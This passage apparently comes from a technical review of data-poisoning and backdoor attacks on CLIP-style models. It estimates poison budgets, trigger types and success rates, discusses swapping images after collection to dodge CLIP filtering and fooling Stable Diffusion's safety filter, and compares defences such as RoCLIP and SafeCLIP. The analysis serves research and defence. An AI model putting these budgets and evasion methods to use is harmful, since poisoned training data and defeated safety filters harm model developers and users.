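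The other ten attacks targeted the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of a list of unsafe concepts, and flags the image if it is too similar to them. Carlini and colleagues chose ten harmless images and used each one to replace 1,000 images that the LAION-400M index marks as unsafe. If the attack works, the filter blocks a harmless image. They didn't test the opposite attack, which would get an unsafe image past the filter.

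The timing of the swap also helps the attacker. When Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-400M, they used an existing CLIP model to drop pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. That check would probably have removed a dog picture with a caption about apples if an attacker had posted it before the data was collected. Swapping the image afterwards avoids the check, unless the person who downloads the dataset repeats it.

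### Which labels an attacker could use

Carlini and Terzis drew their wrong labels at random from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. That wasn't possible here, because each label needed at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, and the domains for all ten labels together could cost no more than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this sum would buy control of about 0.05% of LAION-400M, or roughly 200,000 images, so a label had to appear in about one in 200 of the captions the attacker could control.

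Few labels are that common. Yao and colleagues found fewer than 30 suitable captions per million for more than half of the ImageNet classes. At that rate, 200,000 images would include about six at most, unless one of the domains specialised in the subject, as a defunct fruit shop's might in apples. The 60% success rate is for labels with plenty of captions. For most other labels, an attacker with the same budget couldn't have run an attack of this size.

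Even when a label appears in many captions, those captions may not be good ones for the attack. In captions from the web, the word "apple" often refers to the company, and a caption about a phone would pull the target image towards phones. Captions from one domain may also be very similar to each other. Either problem could explain some of the four failures, but Carlini and colleagues don't report which labels failed.

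### Six of ten and nine of ten

Six successes in ten attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 31% to 83% for the attack's success rate. The successes can't be due to chance, but ten attempts are too few to tell whether the attack usually works or works only a third of the time.

This interval assumes that the ten attacks were independent, but they all shared one training run. If the correlation between the results of any two attacks were 0.1, the ten would provide about as much information as five independent attacks, and the interval would widen to 24–88%.

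For the filter, Carlini and colleagues give a success rate of "above 90%" in the main text and 90% in the appendix. With ten images, a rate above 90% would have to be 100%, so nine successes are more likely. The interval for nine in ten is 60% to 98%, which overlaps with the interval for the label attacks. The difference between six and nine successes could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.30 by Fisher's exact test).

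The filter may be an easier target, though. To change a label, the attacker has to bring the image closer to the "apple" description than to any of the 999 others, including the right one. The filter has no competing labels, so a picture of a dog could stay closest to the dog description and still be similar enough to an unsafe concept for the filter to flag it. The ten filter attacks may also have strengthened each other, because all 10,000 replaced images had captions from the same broad category. If so, a single attack with 1,000 images would do worse.

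It also isn't clear how Carlini and colleagues adapted the filter to their model. Different CLIP models produce different embeddings, so the unsafe concepts need new embeddings for each model, and a similarity threshold that suits one model may be too low for another. They also don't report how many of the ten images the filter would have flagged without an attack. The label results are easier to interpret because each image gets the label with the closest description, which requires no threshold.

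### From 1,000 images to 0.005%

One thousand images out of 400 million is 0.00025%, the figure in the main text. The appendix gives 0.000025%, which is a misprint, since that would be only 100 images. With the dataset's more exact size of 408 million pairs, the figure is 0.000245%.

| Attacks | Replaced images | Share of 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One target | 1,000 | 0.00025% |
| Ten label targets | 10,000 | 0.0025% |
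| All twenty targets | 20,000 | 0.005% |

An attacker with one target would need only the amount of poison in the first row, provided that the twenty attacks didn't make each other more effective. The last row is the total for all twenty attacks, which is half of the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor on CC3M.

### Comparison with the smaller datasets

| | CC3M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
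|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs per target | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Share of the training set | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.00025% |
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| Presentations of each target | 90 | 450 | 32,000 |
| Average gap between presentations | 980 batches | 980 batches | 130 batches |
| Who chooses the captions | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker, from existing ones |
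| Success rate | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The attack on LAION-400M used 333 times as many poisoned pairs as the attack on CC3M, and they made up 2.5 times as large a fraction of the dataset. Despite the larger dataset, the target image came up about once every 130 batches instead of once every 980, because both the poisoned fraction and the batches were larger. The model therefore had fewer updates in which to forget each target between appearances.

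The 60% success rate is close to the 62.5% and 66.7% that Yao and colleagues' attacks with reused captions achieved, even though those attacks used far fewer repetitions, with only 35 poisoned pairs per target. Perhaps existing captions limit the attack to about this level however many the attacker uses, in which case many of the 1,000 replaced images were unnecessary. The different encoder or the large amount of clean data could also have lowered the success rate, and a single experiment that changes all of these at once can't separate their effects.

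This result suggests that larger datasets don't generally need a higher fraction of poison, even though the attack was harder on YFCC-15M. The number of pairs needed for 40% success seemed to rise elevenfold from CC3M to YFCC-15M. If that trend had continued, 40% success on LAION-400M would have taken nearly 5,000 pairs, and 1,000 pairs would have succeeded only about 10% of the time, making six successes in ten extremely unlikely.

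### Why 1,000 is not a minimum

Carlini and colleagues tested only one number of copies, 1,000. That was enough for the six images that the model misclassified in that training run, but 100 might have been enough too. The other four may have needed more copies or better captions. For a dataset of this size, the predicted requirement is three pairs if the count matters and 400 if the fraction does. The successes are compatible with either prediction because 1,000 is above both.

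Testing several budgets wouldn't have required training more models. Since each target has its own poisoned pairs, some targets could have had 10 copies and others 30, 100, 300 or 1,000. With 50 targets at each level, the attacks would replace 72,000 images, or 0.018% of the dataset. One training run would give a rough curve of success against the number of copies, although every point would depend on that run. The main obstacle would be finding enough captions on domains for sale, but a study of budgets alone could use captions from anywhere in the dataset.

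Carlini and colleagues also didn't test a patch-trigger backdoor. They write that controlling 0.01% of a dataset is often enough for existing attacks, but for backdoors this figure comes from CC3M. The same fraction of LAION-400M would be 40,000 pairs, and their experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor would need about that many, far fewer or more.

The choice of encoder adds to the uncertainty, because vision transformers may need more poison than the original backdoor experiments suggest. On CC3M, Huang and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in a ResNet-50 by poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, but used 0.1% for a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides images into smaller squares than the ViT-B/32 does. They describe their poisoning rates as the lowest that worked in a coarse search.

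Bansal and colleagues added a backdoor to a model after it had been trained on 400 million pairs. They fine-tuned OpenAI's released ResNet-50 CLIP model on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The trigger then worked on 94.6% of test images, compared with 0% before, while ordinary accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%.

The relevant poisoning rate is 0.3%, because the 1,500 poisoned pairs competed only with the other pairs in the fine-tuning set. Dividing by 400 million instead gives 0.000375%, which would make it look as if an attack on web-scale training needs remarkably few poisoned pairs. The poisoned pairs also came at the end of training, so the model had no long stretch of clean training in which to forget them. The experiment shows that a well-trained model can still learn a backdoor quickly, but it has little bearing on how many poisoned pairs would survive among 400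 million.

### Tests on about 12 million pairs

Later studies that train CLIP-style models from scratch have mostly used 3 million pairs or fewer. Huang and colleagues used two larger datasets, CC12M (about 12 million captioned images from the web) and RedCaps (a similar number from Reddit). They used a ResNet-50 and poisoned 0.01% of the pairs for each attack.

| Dataset | Patch-trigger backdoor | Targeted misclassification |
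|---|---|---|
| CC12M | 100% of patched images | The one target image |
| RedCaps | 96.9% of patched images | The one target image |

If the datasets were complete, 0.01% would be about 1,200 pairs. The true number was probably lower, because many links no longer work. Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million pairs for CC3M, and they don't say how many they downloaded for the larger datasets.

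Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs can still plant a backdoor when the dataset is about four times the size of CC3M. The results don't show that backdoors get easier to plant as datasets grow, because Huang and colleagues also measured 100% success on their incomplete copy of CC3M, where 0.01% is only about 230 pairs. Some difference from Carlini and Terzis's experiment other than dataset size must explain why Huang and colleagues' rates are so much higher than 50%. At 12 million pairs, a training run for one attack took about 400 GPU-hours, and each backdoor rate appears to come from a single model.

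The targeted results are weaker evidence of the minimum number of poisoned pairs needed. Huang and colleagues report 100% success, but they describe choosing only one random image, with "banana" as the wrong label, so the figure means one success in one attempt on each dataset. They also used up to 400 times as many poisoned pairs as the three that Carlini and Terzis used on CC3M.

Huang and colleagues also found signs of a backdoor that nobody had planted. CC3M contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, about 0.03% of the dataset. The researchers suspected that models had learned the cake as a trigger, and used optimisation to construct a pattern that would bring other images close to that caption. The pattern worked on 98.92% of ImageNet test images when tested on a publicly released OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M.

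Huang and colleagues optimised the pattern on a finished model, so part of its success could come from the optimisation rather than from anything the model had learned about cakes. To check this, they ran the same method on their own CC3M model with a caption about great white sharks. The two resulting patterns worked on 45.37% and 13.09% of images, compared with 92.38% for the cake pattern on that model. The gap makes an accidental backdoor plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the shark patterns started from random values and the cake pattern from a real cake picture. They also don't report how many of the cake pictures are in CC12M, so the result for the larger dataset can't be converted into a number of poisoned pairs.

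## Later experiments and the budgets they used

Bansal and colleagues repeated the patch-trigger backdoor with 300 poisoned pairs in CC3M, and the patch worked on 98.1% of test images. Carlini and Terzis had a 50% success rate with the same number of pairs. None of the later studies in the table below repeats targeted misclassification with three pairs. The closest run used an average of seven or eight pairs per target image in a dataset of under a million pairs, and a little over half of its attacks succeeded.

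Most later experiments use more poison than the original ones because they are meant to test defences. Stopping an attack proves little if the attack would have failed anyway, so researchers choose a budget that works reliably on an undefended model. The table gives success rates without any defence. "New" models were trained from random weights, while the "released" model is one that OpenAI had already trained.

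| Study | Attack | Model | Training data | Poisoned pairs | Fraction | One trial | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis (2022) | Targeted | New ResNet-50 | CC3M | 3 | 0.0001% | One target image in one model | 40% |
| Yang and colleagues (2023) | Targeted | New ResNet-50 | About 770,000 from CC3M, after filtering | 7 or 8 per target | 0.001% | One target image | 54% or 58% |
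| Yang and colleagues (2023) | Targeted | New ResNet-50 | 1 million from CC3M | 50 per target | 0.005% | One of 16 target images | 93.75% |
| *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) | Targeted | New ResNet-50 | CC3M | 1,500, probably per target | 0.05% | One of 16 target images | 93.75% |
| Huang and colleagues (2025) | Targeted | New ResNet-50 | 2.3 million from CC3M | About 230 | 0.01% | The only target image | 100% |
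| *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning* (2025) | Targeted | New ResNet-50 | 1 million from CC3M | 500 or 5,000 | 0.05% or 0.5% | One target image | 93.75% |
| Carlini and Terzis (2022) | Backdoor | New ResNet-50 | CC3M | 300 | 0.01% | 32 models, images per model not stated | 50% |
| Bansal and colleagues (2023) | Backdoor | New ResNet-50 | CC3M | 75 | 0.0025% | One patched image | 95.3% |
| Bansal and colleagues (2023) | Backdoor | New ResNet-50 | CC3M | 300 | 0.01% | One patched image | 98.1% |
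| Bansal and colleagues (2023) | Backdoor | New ResNet-50 | CC3M | 1,500 | 0.05% | One patched image | 99.9% |
| Yang and colleagues (2023) | Backdoor | New ResNet-50 | 1 million from CC3M | 150 | 0.015% | One of 300 patched images | 78% |
| *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) | Backdoor | New ResNet-50 | CC3M | 1,500 | 0.05% | One patched image | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues (2025) | Backdoor | New ResNet-50 | 2.3 million from CC3M | About 230 | 0.01% | One patched image | 100% |
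| Huang and colleagues (2025) | Backdoor | New ViT-B/16 | 2.3 million from CC3M | About 2,300 | 0.1% | One patched image | 99.8% |
| *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning* (2025) | Backdoor | New ResNet-50 | 1 million from CC3M | 500 or 5,000 | 0.05% or 0.5% | One patched image | 93.25% |
| Bansal and colleagues (2023) | Backdoor | Released ResNet-50 | 500,000 from CC3M | 1,500 | 0.3% | One patched image | 94.6% |

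The later rows with 75, 300 and about 230 poisoned pairs confirm the original backdoor budget, all with a poisoned fraction of 0.01% or less. The other backdoor rows use larger fractions, so they show that the attack works but not how little poison it needs. For targeted misclassification, every later row uses at least twice as many poisoned pairs per target as Carlini and Terzis did, and at least ten times the fraction.

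### Why the backdoor did better the second time

Bansal and colleagues put the patch in a random position on each picture, and with 75 poisoned pairs it changed the label of 95% of test images. Carlini and Terzis also placed the patch randomly and used 75 poisoned pairs, but their backdoor z-score was close to zero, which means the patch hardly affected the embeddings. Something other than the poison budget must account for the difference.

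The training settings may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 epochs in batches of 128, compared with up to 30 epochs in batches of 1,024. With 75 poisoned pairs, their model therefore saw the patch 4,800 times, compared with 2,250 times over 30 epochs. It also made about 17 times as many weight updates, and each poisoned image was contrasted with 127 other captions in its batch instead of 1,023.

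Huang and colleagues kept the original batch size and number of epochs, and their patch worked on every test image with only about 230 poisoned pairs. A backdoor can therefore work reliably at this budget without longer training or smaller batches. Their success rate was twice as high as Carlini and Terzis's, although they write that they reproduced those results, apart from the models' ordinary accuracy.

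The captions may matter more. Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training set, while Bansal et al. and Huang et al. used templates such as "a photo of a banana", which closely match a zero-shot classifier's class descriptions. None of the three studies compared the two kinds of caption in an otherwise identical backdoor experiment.

Luck could also explain the later success rates, because each comes from a single model. If the original 50% meant that the backdoor failed completely in half of the models, it would still work in three models in a row one time in eight. The caption explanation seems more likely, but a few more training runs at 300 pairs would settle whether luck played a part.

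Both groups also used only one target label, "banana", and other labels may be harder. A hint of this comes from the version of the attack that adds the patch to pictures whose captions already mention the target and leaves those captions unchanged. For "banana", it succeeded on 83.6% of images with 1,500 poisoned pairs in Bansal and colleagues' experiment and on 95.0% with about 1,600 in Huang and colleagues'. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports only 58.3% for a randomly chosen label on CC3M, with 0.15% of the pairs poisoned, or about 4,500.

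Under Bansal and colleagues' settings, 300 pairs are well above the minimum needed, at least for "banana". Going from 75 pairs to 300 raised the success rate by less than three percentage points, and the researchers tested nothing below 75.

### A linear probe that did inherit the backdoor

Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could fool a zero-shot classifier without fooling a linear probe. Bansal and colleagues trained a linear probe on clean ImageNet images, using the encoder from a model whose training data included 1,500 poisoned pairs. The backdoor's trigger patch fooled the probe on 89.81% of test images, so a probe can inherit a backdoor, at least when the training data contains this many poisoned pairs.

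The average distance between the embeddings of pictures carrying a trigger and those of real bananas was 1.5, where distance is defined as 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.25. The pictures with the trigger formed their own cluster, separate from the real bananas.

This fits the idea that training brings patched pictures close to the target's captions but not to its real pictures. The backdoor may still work on a probe, though, because a probe has to assign one of 1,000 labels to every picture, and it will assign "banana" even if that label fits only slightly better than the rest. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, a trigger can outweigh almost everything else in the picture.

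### The nearest thing to a three-pair test

The smallest budget for targeted misclassification in these studies comes from a test of a defence that failed. Yang and colleagues tested whether they could protect a model by discarding pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. They started with a million pairs and 16 target images, each with 50 poisoned pairs. Because they knew which pairs were poisoned, they could set the filter to discard a chosen share of the poisoned pairs. They then trained a model on what was left.

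| Poisoned pairs discarded | Clean pairs discarded | Average poisoned pairs left per target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 | 93.75% |
| 75% | 15.7% | 12.5 | 58.3% |
| 85% | 23.3% | 7.5 | 58.3% |

Yang and colleagues give a success rate of 53.84% for both filtered models elsewhere in the paper. Either way, the attack worked more than half the time even after the filter had removed more than four fifths of the poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs in a dataset about four times as large, so the two results are compatible.

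These results are hard to compare more closely. Success rates of 58.3% and 53.84% are impossible with 16 targets, but they match seven successes in 12 and seven in 13. Yang and colleagues may have left out targets that had lost all their poisoned pairs, in which case the remaining targets had more than 7.5 pairs each on average, perhaps as many as ten. The filter also started with the pairs that matched worst according to the model, so those it left may have been more effective than a random selection.

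The attack succeeded on every target when Yang and colleagues used 512 poisoned pairs per target, and again when they used 10,000. Since it already succeeded on 15 of 16 targets with 50 pairs, using more than 50 seems to add little when the training set has a million pairs.

*Better Safe than Sorry*, a later paper by the same three researchers, gives a poison rate of 0.05% for its 16 targeted attacks but does not state whether the rate applies to each target or to all of them together. On CC3M, this means 1,500 pairs per target if the rate applies to each, or about 94 if it covers all 16. The first reading is more likely, because their earlier paper gave rates per target.

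Whether the poisoning rate applies to each target or to all 16 together matters most for the paper's smallest dataset, a version of COCO with 80,000 pairs, where ten of the 16 attacks succeeded. Each attack used 40 poisoned pairs if the rate is per target, but only two or three if it covers all 16. The second reading would make this an independent test of the three-pair budget, although in a much smaller dataset.

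### The same fraction in smaller datasets

*Better Safe than Sorry* also tests the patch backdoor at the same 0.05% poisoning rate on four datasets. A backdoor has no separate targets, so the number of poisoned pairs is clear here.

| Dataset | Approximate size | Poisoned pairs at 0.05% | Patched images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 80,000 | 40 | 31.0% |
| Visual Genome | 108,000 | 54 | 1.3% |
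| Sample of CC3M | 1 million | 500 | 100% |
| CC3M | 3 million | 1,500 | 100% |

The backdoor was weak in the two datasets with a few dozen poisoned pairs and worked every time in those with at least 500. If only the fraction mattered, the four success rates should be similar, so this supports the view that an attacker needs a certain number of pairs, whatever fraction they make up.

However, the datasets differ in more than size. Visual Genome's descriptions each cover part of an image, and the researchers joined five of them to make each caption. Models trained on the small datasets also get far fewer weight updates. At 48 epochs and the stated batch sizes, a model gets about 15,000 updates on COCO and 280,000 on CC3M.

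Backdoors could still work on the small datasets. With the Blended trigger, which faintly covers the whole picture, the success rate was 95.3% on COCO and 90.3% on Visual Genome. Those attacks poisoned 0.15% of the pairs, or about 120 in COCO and 160 in Visual Genome. The trigger and the number of pairs both changed, so either could explain the improvement.

Yang and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion and avoid the difference in captions, because all the data come from CC3M. With 150 patched pairs in a million, their attack succeeded on 78% of images. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, the poisoned fraction was six to ten times higher, but the attack succeeded on only 37.5% to 49% of images. Both figures are ranges because the paper gives 90 poisoned pairs in one place and 150 in another, and reports three different success rates for what may be a single model.

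If the smaller sample did contain 150 poisoned pairs, adding 900,000 clean ones did not weaken the attack. The model trained on the larger sample also received about four times as many updates, so it may have learned everything better, including the patch. That would fit Carlini and Terzis's finding that more capable models are easier to backdoor.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning* adds little new evidence, because at least some of its numbers are probably copied from earlier papers. It gives a poison rate of 0.05% in one sentence, but a few lines later gives 0.5% for a million pairs from CC3M and 5% for backdoors on COCO. Its success rate for the patch on COCO is 31.0%, exactly as in *Better Safe than Sorry*, although 5% would be 4,000 poisoned pairs instead of 40. The accuracy figures for its undefended model also match Yang and colleagues' on all ten test datasets.

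### Other triggers need more poison

The 300-pair figure is for a small, visible patch. Less conspicuous triggers have generally needed more. *Better Safe than Sorry* uses a poisoning rate of 0.05% for the patch but 0.15% for Blended, WaNet (which slightly warps the picture) and patches with unchanged captions, because lower rates failed in those cases.

Huang and colleagues searched in coarse steps for the lowest workable poisoning rate for each of several other triggers. For a ResNet-50, they settled on 0.1%, or about 2,300 pairs, for five triggers that include a photo filter and a faint wave pattern. That is ten times their budget for the patch, yet four of the five had lower success rates than the patch, between 67.3% and 83.8%. They took the patch's 0.01% rate from Carlini and Terzis without searching for a minimum, so fewer pairs might also be enough to reach the 100% success they reported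 for it.

The success rate also depends on the encoder. In a ViT-B/16, poisoning 0.1% of the pairs was enough for the patch to succeed on 99.8% of images, but WaNet succeeded on only 12.2%, compared with 83.8% in the ResNet-50. Patches with unchanged captions succeeded on 19.0%, compared with 95.0% in the ResNet-50.

### Fine-tuning a released model

Bansal and colleagues achieved 94.6% success by fine-tuning OpenAI's released model on data that was 0.3% poison. Because the poison was in the fine-tuning data, this result is not a replication on 400 million pairs. Over five epochs, the model saw the patch 7,500 times among 2.5 million examples. It learned the backdoor even though the initial learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 500 times lower than in their runs from scratch.

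Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives some idea of how well a backdoor survives clean training. They fine-tuned their CC3M model, which had been trained with 1,500 poisoned pairs, on 100,000 clean pairs for ten epochs, using the ordinary contrastive loss.

| Trigger | Success before clean fine-tuning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% | 99.8% |
| Blended | 99.45% | 99.0% |
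| WaNet | 99.17% | 98.0% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 83.58% | 70.12% |

The patch backdoor was almost intact after more than 15,000 batches with no poisoned pairs. In the repetition-and-forgetting model, this means the share of the backdoor's effect that survives between poisoned pairs can be very close to 1, which favours the count hypothesis. But the learning rate was a fiftieth of the initial rate in pre-training, so the clean data changed the weights slowly. The backdoor was also fully formed before these batches, and the first faint effect of a single poisoned pair may fade much faster.

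Three models, each with a different trigger or kind of caption, lost at most about one percentage point, while the model with the weakest backdoor lost 13. An attack that barely works may therefore be easier to dilute than one that works well. If so, attacks that use close to the minimum number of poisoned pairs could still need more pairs as the dataset grows.

### When the developer trains with a defence

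These budgets are for ordinary training, and some defences raise them considerably. Yang and colleagues' RoCLIP periodically matches each image with the most similar caption from a random pool instead of its own. With 50 poisoned pairs per target, it cut targeted success from 93.75% to 12.5%, or two targets in 16. It also cut the success of the 150-pair backdoor from 78% to zero. When it rematched more often, no targeted attack succeeded with 5,000 pairs per target, and two in 16 succeeded with 10,000. An attacker would have needed at least 100 times the budget that worked on the undefended model.

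Sixteen targets are too few to prove complete protection, because the true success rate could be as high as 19% even if all 16 attacks fail. In later tests of RoCLIP on a million pairs from CC3M, *Better Safe than Sorry* reports that no targeted attack succeeded, whereas *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning* reports a 56.25% success rate, possibly with ten times as much poison. *Better Safe than Sorry* also proposes SafeCLIP, a defence that at first matches images with captions only for pairs that seem safe. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, SafeCLIP reduced the success of both the targeted attack and the patch backdoor to zero on all four datasets. When the rate doubled on the million-pair sample, one targeted attack in 16 succeeded.

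Huang and colleagues stopped the patch backdoor by discarding the most unusual 1% of their data, about 23,000 pairs, and training again. Other changes to training hardly affect the number of poisoned pairs needed. Bansal and colleagues trained from the start with an added loss that compares images with images and captions with captions, and 1,500 poisoned pairs still made the patch work on 90.72% of pictures.

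Defenses against poisoning can lower a model's accuracy. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports that, for models trained on CC3M, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy was 19.4% with ordinary training, 18.2% with SafeCLIP and 5.8% with RoCLIP. A budget measured against one attack also may not hold for another. Yao and colleagues report that captions written by ToxicTextCLIP also succeeded against RoCLIP.
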